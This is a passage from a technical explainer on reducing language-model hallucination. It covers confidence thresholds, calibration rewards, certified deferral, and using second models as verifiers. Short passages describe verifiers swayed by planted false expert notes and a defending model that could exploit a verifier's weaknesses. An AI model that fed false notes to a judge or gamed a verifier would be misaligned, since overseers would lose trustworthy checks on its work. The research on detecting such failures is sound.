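3. Under such grading, a guess never scores worse than silence and sometimes scores better.
4. Developers train and select models for their benchmark scores, so the models learn to guess.
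5. Benchmarks that state a penalty for errors would remove the incentive.

Kalai and colleagues prove the claim about pretraining by using the model as a test of whether a text is valid. A text counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above a cut-off. The proof shows that the model generates errors at a rate at least about twice its error rate on this test, minus some correction terms. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate should be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% wrong.

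The bound applies to a model that has only been pretrained, and later training can teach the model to abstain. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* makes this point to counter the common belief that hallucinations are inevitable. The bound also leaves some errors unexplained. Books and articles usually appear many times online, so the bound predicts few invented references, yet these are a prominent kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models store such titles poorly. The same may be true of court cases, which later opinions cite repeatedly.

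The researchers checked the claim about benchmarks against ten that feature on well-known leaderboards. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, and its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for an unhelpful reply but a 5 or 6 for a fair one with factual errors. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that the models used to score answers during training may also give higher scores to confident, wordy ones. If so, rewriting the benchmarks would remove only part of the pressure to guess.

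Right-or-wrong grading sets k to 0, so the threshold is 0 and even a guess with a 5% chance of being right raises the expected score. This is still true with web search, because some searches fail.

The weakest step in the argument is from benchmark scores to model behaviour. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and left 2.6% unanswered. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and left 63.2% unanswered. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made more than three times as many errors. This gives developers an incentive to build models that guess. But OpenAI released GPT-5-mini anyway, so developers can and sometimes do resist that incentive.

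Training experiments give more direct support. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a small model by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and adjusts the model towards those that score well. Right answers scored 1 and wrong ones 0. On six question sets outside the training material, accuracy hardly changed, but calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46 and AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.50, the level expected by chance.

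The proposed remedy is to state the penalty for wrong answers in the question, as some human exams do. For a 75% confidence threshold, the penalty would be 3 points per wrong answer. (The 2025 preprint prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) Kalai and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more as the penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 they all scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

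Stating a penalty for wrong answers changed which methods looked worthwhile. The researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This lowered Gemini 3 Pro's ordinary accuracy from 71% to 61%, which would give a developer a reason to reject the method. With a stated penalty of 1, however, the method raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55. The researchers concede that users rarely state a threshold when they ask ordinary questions, so models that behave well when given one may not do so in everyday use.

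### Stating the payoffs in the prompt

A model told to abstain below a confidence threshold can abstain more often without applying the threshold. Moon tested this on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a stated threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without it, the higher threshold made the models abstain slightly less.

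The individual decisions were also inconsistent. On an average of 13.5% of questions, and 40% for one version, a model declined to answer at one threshold but answered at a stricter one, which no fixed estimate of its chance of being right could justify. These models are small, and the four leading models did respond to the penalty, though not enough.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, got better results from prompting by combining a request for the model's confidence, a list of payoffs (+1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, +0.4 for "I don't know") and five short principles about truthfulness, humility and evidence. They tested the prompt on PopQA, which has many questions about little-known facts. When a model abstained, they then made it guess to see whether it had withheld a right answer or a wrong one.

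| Model | Answered, plain prompt | Wrong among these | Answered, I-CALM | Wrong among these | Wrong with a simple threshold at the same coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97% | 53.3% | 56% | 35.5% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 44.4% | 71% | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96% | 68.3% | 45% | 51.5% | 57.1% |

The last column shows the results of plain thresholding, which ranks answers by stated confidence and keeps the top ones until coverage matches I-CALM's. I-CALM did better than plain thresholding on two models but worse on GPT-5 mini, so its advantage is uncertain. Both methods are far better than accepting every answer.

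All three components contributed on GPT-5 mini. Without the payoffs, coverage rose to 76% and the error rate among answers rose to 43%. Without the principles, coverage was 68% and the error rate was 42%. Without the request for confidence, coverage fell to 25%. A simple instruction to say "I don't know" when unsure had a similar effect, and it made Llama 3 answer only 0.2% of the questions.

By the formula above, I-CALM's payoffs imply a threshold of (1 + 0.4)/2 = 70%, so a well-calibrated model that applied that threshold would get fewer than 30% of its answers wrong. None of the three models did. Zong and colleagues also tested GPT-5 mini without the principles, raising the penalty for an error from 1 to 100, which moves the threshold from 70% to 99.4%. The error rate among answers stayed at about 42%. They then set the reward for abstaining at 40, forty times the reward for a right answer,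 so that answering could never score higher than abstaining. The model still gave 68% of the answers it had right instead of abstaining. Stated payoffs encourage caution, but a designer who needs a particular threshold should apply it in a program outside the model.

### Training for calibrated confidence

Training can change the confidence itself. Damani and colleagues had a model write an answer and a confidence c, and rewarded it with

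reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − (c − (1 if right, 0 if wrong))²

The subtracted part is the Brier score. A right answer at 90% confidence scores 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, a wrong one at 90% scores −0.81, and a wrong one at 10% scores −0.01. If the stated confidence is c and the answer's true chance of being right is q, the average reward is q² − (c − q)². For a given answer, this is highest when c = q, so the model does best by reporting the true chance. The average reward is then q², which grows with q, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

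A scoring rule with the first property is called proper, but not every proper rule has the second. With the logarithmic score, another common proper rule, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right gets −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence gets 0. A model could therefore get a better result by answering wrongly on purpose. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty cannot exceed 1.

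On the kind of question used in training, the calibration error was 0.03 with this reward and 0.37 with the right-or-wrong reward, while accuracy was almost the same (62.1% against 63.0%). On the six unfamiliar question sets, the error was 0.21, against 0.46. AUROC, which relabelling can't improve, rose from 0.50 to 0.69 on familiar questions and to 0.68 on unfamiliar ones. An average error of 21 points is still too large to take the stated confidence literally on a new kind of question.

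A second approach trains the model to follow a confidence threshold given in the prompt. Earlier attempts failed, and *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to how the training algorithm scales rewards. The algorithm samples several answers to each question, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If four of eight answers are right and four are wrong, the rewards are 1 and −1 at a 50% target, and 1 and −9 at a 90% target. Subtracting and dividing turns both sets into +1 and −1, so the model never learns that errors are penalized more at the higher target.

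He and colleagues dropped the division. Since the penalty grows without limit as the target nears 100%, they also gradually scaled down the rewards at high targets during training. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, their 4-billion-parameter model went from abstaining on 19% of questions to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%, 9 points short of the highest target. A 30-billion-parameter version almost always met its targets on the eight benchmarks combined. But on SimpleQA alone, which covers the kind of obscure facts where abstention is most useful, it fell short by an average of 37 points, no better than a model with ordinary training.

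### Certifying a threshold on labelled data

None of these methods promises a particular error rate. A designer can get such a promise, under one strong assumption, by testing the threshold on answers already marked right or wrong. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, sets out a procedure:

1. Collect marked answers to questions like those the system will face. Shen used 200 per benchmark.
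2. Fit a calibration map, which turns stated confidence into a realistic probability. Shen's map computes a × ln(c/(1 − c)) + b and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The fit picks the a and b that best predict which answers are right.
3. Treat each distinct confidence value as a possible threshold. For each one, count the accepted answers and the errors among them.
4. Compute an upper bound on the true error rate behind each count.
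5. Tighten the bounds to allow for the number of thresholds tried, then choose the lowest threshold whose bound is within the tolerated risk. If none qualifies, send every case to a person.

The bound in step 4 is the Clopper–Pearson limit, the highest true error rate at which there would still be a 5% chance of seeing this few errors. The calculation is simplest with no errors. If the true error rate is r, the chance that 300 accepted answers are all correct is (1 − r)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives r = 0.0099, so the upper bound is about 1%. In the running example, 40 of the 800 accepted answers are wrong, so the observed error rate is 5% and the bound is about 6.5%.

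Step 5 is necessary because a designer who tries 20 thresholds has 20 chances of a lucky result. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 20. Setting (1 − r)³⁰⁰ equal to 0.0025 gives a bound of 2%, twice the earlier one. With this correction, the true selective risk is within the bound at least 95% of the times somebody follows the procedure. This guarantee does not apply to any single answer, and some topics may have a much higher error rate than the average.

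Shen applied the procedure to eleven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on school science questions (ARC-Challenge) and on questions built around popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The procedure certified a 20% risk limit for only three of the 22 combinations of model and question set, and a 10% limit for none. Two of the three were on science questions, where the models were already wrong only 8% and 12% of the time and the threshold accepted nearly every answer. In the third, Qwen2.5-14B answered 43.6% of the misconception questions and got 14.2% of those wrong, compared with 21.5% across all the misconception questions.

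The small samples partly explain the lack of certificates at 10%. With 20 candidate thresholds, a 10% certificate allows at most 8 errors in 200 accepted answers. A model with a true error rate of 8% would usually fail, even though it meets the target.

Shen also proves limits that more data can't remove. Relabelling confidence values without changing their order leaves the risk–coverage curve and AUROC unchanged. Some maps can't repair calibration either. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a but has no b, can pull confidence towards 50% but never across it. If a model always states more than 50% confidence and is right less than half the time, its calibration error after temperature scaling stays above 50% minus its accuracy. Qwen2.5-0.5B was right on 22.4% of the misconception questions, so its error had to stay above 27.6 points. Temperature scaling left an error of 28.3 points, while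 the map with b left 6.0.

Conformal prediction, a related family of methods, usually returns a set of answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one for, say, 90% of questions. A program scores the right answers to a batch of questions with known answers and finds the score that 90% of them reach, with a small correction for the size of the batch. For a new question, it includes every option that reaches that score, so a doubtful question may produce a set of three or four options. This guarantee covers all questions, whereas Shen's certificate limits the errors among the answers that the system accepts, which is the kind of guarantee a designer needs to release single answers without review.

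### When the questions change

Suppose a firm certifies its threshold on well-known appellate cases, and its lawyers later ask about obscure trial orders. Selective risk is 5% on the appellate questions and 25% on the trial-order questions. If trial-order questions make up 30% of the accepted answers, the overall risk is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 25% = 11%, while the certificate still shows 6.5%.

The arithmetic behind the certificate is still correct, but the certificate depends on new questions coming from the same distribution as the marked ones, and they no longer do. The 800 marked answers were a fair sample of the old work and contain no information about trial orders. Conformal guarantees depend on a similar premise and fail in the same way.

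Shen set confidence thresholds on the science questions to keep the error rate among accepted answers to 20%, then applied the same thresholds to the misconception questions. All five models tested exceeded that limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points, so in the worst case about half of the accepted answers were wrong.

Refitting the calibration map on the new questions helped only some models. It cut Gemma 3 12B's excess from 12.6 points to 0.9, because the same stated confidence now corresponded to a lower chance of being right. Llama 3.1 8B stayed about 30 points over, because its confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Refitting also requires someone to notice the change and then obtain marked answers to the new questions.

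Whether the new questions are harder or easier also matters. Moon fitted a 75% threshold on TriviaQA, a set of general trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, which is harder. The models answered 29% of the questions, and fewer than 75% of those answers were right. A threshold fitted on PopQA was too strict for TriviaQA, so the models withheld more answers than necessary, but the answers they gave were still reliable. When designers can't predict what users will ask, it is safer to fit the threshold on hard questions.

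### What abstention costs in coverage

The experiment with paired replies shows the drawback for the four leading models. The shares below are calculated from the published SimpleQA scores and are accurate to about a percentage point.

| Model | Right / wrong / unanswered, normally | Right / wrong / unanswered, abstaining when replies differ | Selective risk, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 / 1 | 61 / 9 / 30 | 28% → 13% |
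| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 / 7 | 42 / 14 / 44 | 47% → 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 / 4 | 36 / 15 / 49 | 49% → 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 / 33 | 34 / 20 / 46 | 45% → 37% |

Gemini 3 Pro lost 10 right answers per 100 questions and avoided 19 wrong ones, so withholding is worthwhile whenever a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. The other three models avoided even more wrong answers for each right answer lost. But the models answered only 51% to 70% of the questions, and 13% to 37% of those answers were still wrong. Presumably the models repeat many of these errors from one reply to the next. SimpleQA is deliberately hard and newer models have replaced these four, so withholding should lose fewer right answers on everyday questions.

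Reaching a lower error rate requires withholding more answers. In Sedoc and colleagues' system, a second model challenges each answer. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 answering and the smaller Haiku 4.5 verifying, the system accepted answers to 77% of the GPQA Diamond science questions, and 84.2% of those answers were right. With GPT-5.4 and its own smaller version, 97.6% of accepted answers were right, but the system accepted answers to only 43% of the questions. About 63% of the answers it withheld were also right. By the payoff formula, withholding that group is worthwhile only if the penalty for an error is more than 1.7 times the reward for a right answer.

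## Using a second model to check an answer

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time will pass any test based on its own consistency. A second model from another company may answer differently and expose the error. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reports a survey by the research company GWI in which UK business leaders described using one AI to fact-check another. In the same survey, 56% of leaders said they had relied on AI output for an important decision and later found it was false or misleading.

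### Four kinds of cross-check

| Kind | What the second model does | Sees the first answer? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent answer | Answers the same question, and a program compares the two answers | No | Match or mismatch |
| Verifier | Reads the question and the answer, then judges the answer | Yes | Accept or reject, or a score |
| Surprise | Reads the answer while a program records how likely it finds each word | Yes | A number |
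| Deliberation | Challenges the first model, which defends its answer | Yes | A verdict after an exchange |

The lawyer in *Noland* used the second kind of check. For the first kind, the lawyer would have asked Claude, Gemini and Grok what *Schimmel v. Levin* decided without showing them the brief.

Independent answers are easy to compare when they are short, such as a number or the name of a court, but much harder when the task is to write a brief or repair a program, because two good solutions can look completely different. A verifier can read work of any length. Measuring surprise takes the least compute because the second model reads the answer in one pass and writes nothing.

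### The premises behind cross-checking

The argument for cross-checking has four premises:

1. The checker is accurate enough to separate right answers from wrong ones.
2. It makes its errors on different questions from the first model.
3. Reading the first model's answer does not sway it.
4. When the two models disagree, someone can settle which of them is right.

If the first premise fails, the checker's verdicts are mostly noise. If the third fails, the checker may accept an error that it would never have made by itself. Independent answering satisfies the third premise automatically, while the other three kinds of check have to earn it. (The second premise is the subject of the next section.)

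### How accurate verifiers are

A checker can go wrong by accepting a wrong answer or by rejecting a right one. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on the checkers used in training, finds that language models tend towards accepting answers. One model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. One exception is AceMath-7B-RM, a specialised model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

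The table applies these rates to the 1,000 claims, of which the first model got 900 right and 100 wrong.

| Check | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The flag in the running example | 760 | 40 | 80% | 5.0% |
| Lenient verifier | 754 | 34 | 79% | 4.3% |
| Strict verifier | 547 | 2 | 55% | 0.4% |

The lenient verifier does only slightly better than the flag. The strict one looks excellent if a reviewer can check the other 451 claims, but its figures probably overstate its performance. The researchers created the wrong answers in its test by corrupting right ones, and such errors may be easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes.

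Checkers written as programs are usually too strict. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models each wrote programs to check the work of AI agents. The programs accepted between 21% and 70% of valid solutions, depending on the model, and rejected between 79% and 96% of invalid ones. Even the programs written by GPT-6 Astra, which came first overall, were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. Presumably a program written in advance can't anticipate every valid way of doing a task.

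A verifier's error rate also depends on which model wrote the answers. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), the open model Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematics answers written by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves, which a verifier can notice. A strong model that makes an early mistake tends to reason consistently from it, so the solution looks sound. Part of the drop could also be because the verifier and the stronger model both come from Alibaba's Qwen line. In either case, a company that upgrades its answering model has to retest its verifier.

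Running the same verifier several times may not help. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) treats the chance of a false acceptance as varying from one wrong answer to another, rather than as fixed for the verifier. Suppose a verifier accepts 34 of 100 wrong answers. If every wrong answer had a 34% chance of getting through each run, a second run would cut the number to about 12 and a third to about 4. But if the verifier always accepts the same 34, all 34 remain however many times it runs. Real verifiers are somewhere between these extremes.

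Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models as solvers and verifiers on nine sets of problems. They measured the benefit as

verifier gain = accuracy among accepted answers − accuracy among all answers

For the lenient verifier above, the gain is 95.7% − 90% = 5.7 points. It predicts how much accuracy would improve if the first model kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer. Gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when it checked a model from a different family. They were also larger on mathematics and logic than on other subjects. Better solvers were more accurate verifiers overall, but they accepted more of the wrong answers from their own family. Lu and colleagues suggest that having the same model check its answer again adds little because newer models already check themselves while solving. They found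 phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models, compared with 1–2% for two older families.

A verifier can do more harm than good when the questions are too hard for it. Sedoc and colleagues also ran their challenge-and-defence system on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions.

| Answering model | Verifier | Right among accepted answers | Right among the rest |
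|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.4% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 31.0% |

With the weakest pair, the answers the verifier accepted were less likely to be right than those it rejected. Sedoc and colleagues think Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate at all. They describe this reversal as a warning sign that can be detected without known answers, but that can't be correct, because detecting it requires knowing which answers are right. A designer without an answer key would see only that the verifier accepted 31% of answers, which looks like healthy caution.

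### Whether reading the answer sways the verifier

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) used small Qwen3 models to test how often a judge accepts wrong answers to grade-school math problems. When the prompt showed the judge an answer and told it to work out the problem and compare, it accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When the judge had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted 1.2%. The judge was the same model and could see the answer in both cases, so the difference came from the order of the steps.

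Committing first works because it limits how often the judge can accept a wrong answer. If the judge solves the problem independently and accepts only an exact match, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. The judge in this test got about 7% of the relevant problems wrong when it solved them independently, so it should have accepted at most 7% of the wrong answers. When told to recompute, it accepted 71.9%, which means that its solutions were following the answers it had been shown.

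Having the judge commit to its own answer first worked so well partly because these problems were easy for it. When the judge can't solve a question, its own answer will usually be wrong, and it will then reject right answers along with wrong ones.

A judge with direct access to the evidence can still be swayed by a false note about the work. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) studies judges that can use tools to inspect an agent's work. In its leading example, an agent had to move 200 rows of data into a new database. One judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived and scored the work 0.99. A second judge confirmed this too, but it had also received a false note from a supposed expert who had screened the work. It scored the work 0.70 and failed it.

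Telling a model to ignore such a hint does not reliably work. *Who Makes the Decision?* (2026), an audit of a system that monitors cryptocurrency transactions, cites experiments by Lou and Sun in which models' estimates shifted towards a number in the prompt. The estimates still shifted when the models reasoned step by step or were explicitly told to ignore the number. The audit therefore changed the system's structure instead of its prompt. This is simple to do for short answers, because the program can get the second model's answer before showing it the first model's.

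### Measuring the second model's surprise

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, skip the verdict altogether. They feed the question and the first model's answer through a second model and read off the probability that the second model gave to each token of the answer. Cross-model perplexity averages these into one number:

CMP = exp(−(1 ÷ T) × sum over tokens t of ln p(token t))

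Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, and p is the second model's probability for a token, given the question and the tokens before it. For a one-token answer, CMP is 1/p, so a probability of 50% gives a CMP of 2 and a probability of 1% gives a CMP of 100. For a two-token answer with probabilities of 50% and 2%, CMP is 10.

A companion measure, cross-model entropy, is the average uncertainty of the second model at the same positions:

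CME = −(1 ÷ T) × sum over tokens t of (sum over possible tokens v of p(v) × ln p(v))

Suppose a model is asked when the United States entered the Second World War and answers 1942, with each year counting as one token. If a second model gives 98% to 1941, 1% to 1942 and 1% to 1943, the perplexity (CMP) is 100 because the first model's answer has a probability of only 1%. The entropy (CME) is only 0.11 because nearly all the probability is on one year. If the second model instead spreads its probability evenly over ten years, including 1942, the CMP is 10 and the CME is 2.30. CMP therefore detects disagreement with the first model's answer, while CME detects uncertainty in the second model.

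On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, CMP had an average AUROC of 0.73 over 15 pairs of models, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own token entropy. CMP was the better signal in 12 of the 15 pairs. In one of those 12, the first model's entropy was no better than chance at finding its errors (0.50), while CMP reached 0.90 with a similar-sized second model from another company.

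The result is less impressive on other tests. The next table covers the pairs in which the checker was at least five percentage points more accurate than the first model. TriviaQA is a set of trivia questions, which the models answered with and without a relevant passage. GSM8K is the set of grade-school math problems that Zhou used.

| Signal (average AUROC) | MMLU | TriviaQA, with passage | TriviaQA, no passage | GSM8K |
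|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model asked whether the answer is true | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Second model answers, and a program compares | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| First model's semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Comparing independent answers was the best cross-check in every column, by a wide margin on mathematics. It takes more compute because the second model has to write out an answer. Asking the second model directly whether an answer was right was close to useless, but these were small models giving one-word verdicts without reasoning, so the row is weak evidence about how a strong verifier that reasons first would perform.

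In many of these pairs the second model was also much more accurate than the first. A designer who could run the second model on every question would do better to use it alone. Surprise is useful when generating every answer with the second model would take too much compute but having it read them would not, or when the two models are about equally good. On MMLU, the accuracy gap made no difference to how well CMP worked, which is encouraging for pairs of about equal accuracy. On TriviaQA, CMP worked better when the second model had more factual knowledge. For one pair of nearly equal models, the AUROC fell to 0.42, worse than chance, apparently because both lacked the same facts. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters, and Gorbett and Jana did not test a second model weaker than the first.

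### Adding disagreement between models to variation within one

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, start from the repeated sampling that semantic entropy uses and extend it to several models. A program scores the similarity of two replies, with 1 for the same meaning and lower values for different ones. It then computes three quantities:

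variation within the model = 1 − average similarity among the model's own replies

total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between its replies and those of other models

disagreement between models = total uncertainty − variation within the model

Suppose a model names the California Court of Appeal in all ten of its replies. Its internal variation is 0, the best possible score. If other models name that court in only two of their eight replies, and unrelated answers count as 0, the total uncertainty is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75, all of it from disagreement between models. Although the total is defined as a sum of two parts, it can be calculated without separately measuring the model's agreement with itself, so the method in effect compares the model with other models instead of with itself.

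Hamidieh and colleagues tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks, including question answering, translation and summarising. In the 5% of cases where a model's own replies varied least, there was clearly more disagreement between models on wrong answers than on right ones. This difference was largest where the model looked most certain and faded as its replies became more varied. Some earlier systems consult a second model only when the first seems unsure. This finding suggests that they skip the cases where a second opinion would be most informative.

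The improvement in overall ranking was uneven. With the same number of samples, total uncertainty beat internal variation on average in every task, by up to 0.15 AUROC. On SimpleQA, it raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The effect was smaller still for a system that withholds answers. When the system answered 80% of questions, total uncertainty raised accuracy from 66.2% to 69.2% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and from 69.0% to 70.2% on TriviaQA.

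The method needs questions with one right answer. Two good summaries of an article may share few sentences, and the program counts their differences as disagreement. Gains were also small on step-by-step mathematics, where models can reach the same result through different steps.

### Making one model defend its answer

In Sedoc and colleagues' challenge-and-defence system, the first model makes a case for its answer in three to five small claims. At each turn, the verifier can challenge, accept or reject the case. If it hasn't reached a verdict after 12 turns, the case counts as rejected. Splitting the case into claims is meant to help because a verifier may be able to detect that one step doesn't follow from the previous one even when it couldn't have solved the problem itself.

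On the GPQA science questions, sampling Claude Sonnet 4.6 eight times and keeping only unanimous answers gave 91.5% accuracy at 72% coverage. This was better than deliberation between Sonnet and a Haiku 4.5 verifier, which gave 84.2% accuracy at 77% coverage but used about three model calls per question instead of eight. Requiring the verifier to raise at least one challenge before accepting an answer increased accuracy to 89.9%, but it lowered coverage to 65% and doubled the number of calls to about six. For this pair, then, deliberation saves money but doesn't match the quality of sampling.

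Deliberation catches some errors that agreement between samples misses. Sonnet's eight samples agreed on 142 of the 198 questions, and 12 of those unanimous answers were wrong. Deliberation rejected eight of the 12. A system that required answers to pass both tests would answer 107 questions with four errors, but it would withhold 27 right answers that agreement alone would let through. Adding deliberation is worthwhile when an error does more than about three times as much harm as a right answer does good.

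Using a second model also helped. When Sonnet played both parts in a single reply, it always accepted its own case unless the prompt required it to raise a challenge. Even then, accepted answers were only 14 points more accurate than the rest, compared with 32 points when Haiku was the verifier.

All this assumes that the first model is defending the answer it judges best. A model with some reason to win the argument could exploit the verifier's weaknesses. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) sets a much higher standard, requiring that the chance that the verifier will accept a false claim stay below a known limit whatever strategy the defender uses. Sedoc and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary language models do not guarantee this.

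### Checking an answer step by step

Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, built a verifier that checks an answer step by step instead of judging it as a whole. It rewrites the solution as a list of what is known at each stage. Each change from one stage to the next must be justified by a citation, a computation, or a fact given in the problem, and separate judges check whether the justification covers the entire change. An assumption that could go unnoticed in ordinary prose has to appear as a new item on the list, where a judge can question it.

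The researchers compared Theoria with two simpler verifiers, Claude Opus and OpenAI's Codex, which each read a whole solution and gave it a score. All three assessed answers to 185 questions from a cleaned-up version of Humanity's Last Exam. Theoria certified 105 answers, and 91.4% of them matched the answer key. The match rate was 92.4% for the 105 answers Opus scored highest and 93.3% for Codex's top 105. Theoria's more elaborate procedure therefore did not improve accuracy over the simpler verifiers.

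The three verifiers accepted largely different wrong answers. Of the 14 wrong answers that Theoria or Opus accepted, only two were accepted by both. Of the 11 that Theoria or Codex accepted, four were accepted by both. Accepting only answers that both Theoria and Opus approved raised accuracy to 96.1%, at 42% coverage.

Saldivar and Slivinski attribute this to the different designs, but their figures don't establish it. Opus and Codex have the same design, and they too shared four of 11. The numbers are also small. The answering model got 30 of the 185 questions wrong, and each verifier let through seven or eight of these. Two verifiers that each picked eight of the 30 at random would share about two. So Theoria and Opus overlapped about as much as unrelated verifiers would, and the pairs that included Codex overlapped about twice as much.

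A second experiment gives better evidence for the step-by-step design. The researchers planted one error in each of 95 proofs and used the same model, GPT-5.5 with web search, for both kinds of check. The step-by-step judges caught 90 of the errors and the whole-proof judge caught 79. Most of the difference came from hidden assumptions, where the step-by-step judges caught 29 of 32 and the whole-proof judge caught 20. Both methods caught 19 of 20 arithmetic errors. For invented citations, the problem in *Noland*, the step-by-step judges caught all 20 and the whole-proof judge caught 18, so a verifier that can search the web may not need an elaborate design to find most invented citations.

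### What a disagreement leaves open

When two models give different answers, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Suppose a second model is also right on 900 of the 1,000 yes/no claims, and the two models disagree on 120. Exactly one model is right on each of those 120 claims, and since both have the same total, each must be right on 60. Switching to the second model's answer whenever they disagree would therefore fix 60 errors and create 60 new ones. The disagreement still helps identify answers that are more likely to be wrong, since half of the first model's answers on those 120 claims are wrong, compared with 10% overall.

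If the second model were right on 950 claims, it would be right in 85 of the 120 disagreements. Always siding with it would then help, but would give the same answers as using it alone.

When two models disagree, their confidence is a poor guide to which one is right. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested verifiers that decide whether a reference in a paper is real. Two large open models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2, disagreed on 225 of 1,119 references. Each had a median confidence of 95% both when it was right and when it was wrong.

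Stronger models with web search also disagree often. Lenz Research's *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) compared five leading models' ratings of claims that users had submitted to Lenz, a fact-checking company. The models were Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, and each chose one of five verdicts from "True" to "False". They did not all choose the same verdict on 632 of 997 claims (63%).

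That figure overstates the disagreement. On 400 of the 632 claims, the verdicts were at most one step apart, as with "True" and "Mostly True". They were two or more steps apart on 23% of all claims, and on 3% one model chose "True" while another chose "False". The 23% figure is more useful for anyone building a cross-check, because differences of two or more steps are hard to attribute to unclear boundaries between labels. A company that sells fact-checking has an interest in showing that general-purpose models can't agree, though this one has published its data and method.

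Lenz Research had no known correct verdicts to compare against, so it couldn't determine whether the dissenting model was usually wrong or usually the only one that was right. It found that confidence is a more useful signal from a whole panel than from a single model. On the 451 claims where all five models rated their confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10, only 3% of the verdicts were two or more steps apart. Shared high confidence predicts that the models will agree, but they can agree on something false.

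Asking more models to judge a dispute doesn't necessarily settle it. Nine of the answers that Theoria certified differed from the answer key, so Saldivar and Slivinski had a panel of four AI judges compare the two answers, once with their sources hidden and once with them shown. The panel consistently backed Theoria's answer in two cases and the key's in one, and the other six stayed unresolved. These were expert questions where even the official answer was debatable, but many disputes are easier to settle because there is evidence outside the models. A program can run a test on a disputed patch, and anyone can open *Schimmel v. Levin* to see whether it contains the quotation.

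## What a two-model check misses when both models are wrong

Comparing two models' answers can flag an error only when the models disagree. If both accept the same false answer, the check misses the error, and the second model appears to have confirmed it. How often this false agreement happens depends on each model's error rate and on how much the two models' errors fall on the same questions.

### How often two models are wrong together

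Suppose two models judge the same yes/no claims. Let E₁ be 1 for each claim the first model gets wrong and 0 for each claim it gets right, and define E₂ the same way for the second model. The averages of E₁ and E₂ are the two models' error rates, p₁ and p₂. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both models are wrong, so its average is the fraction of claims that both get wrong.

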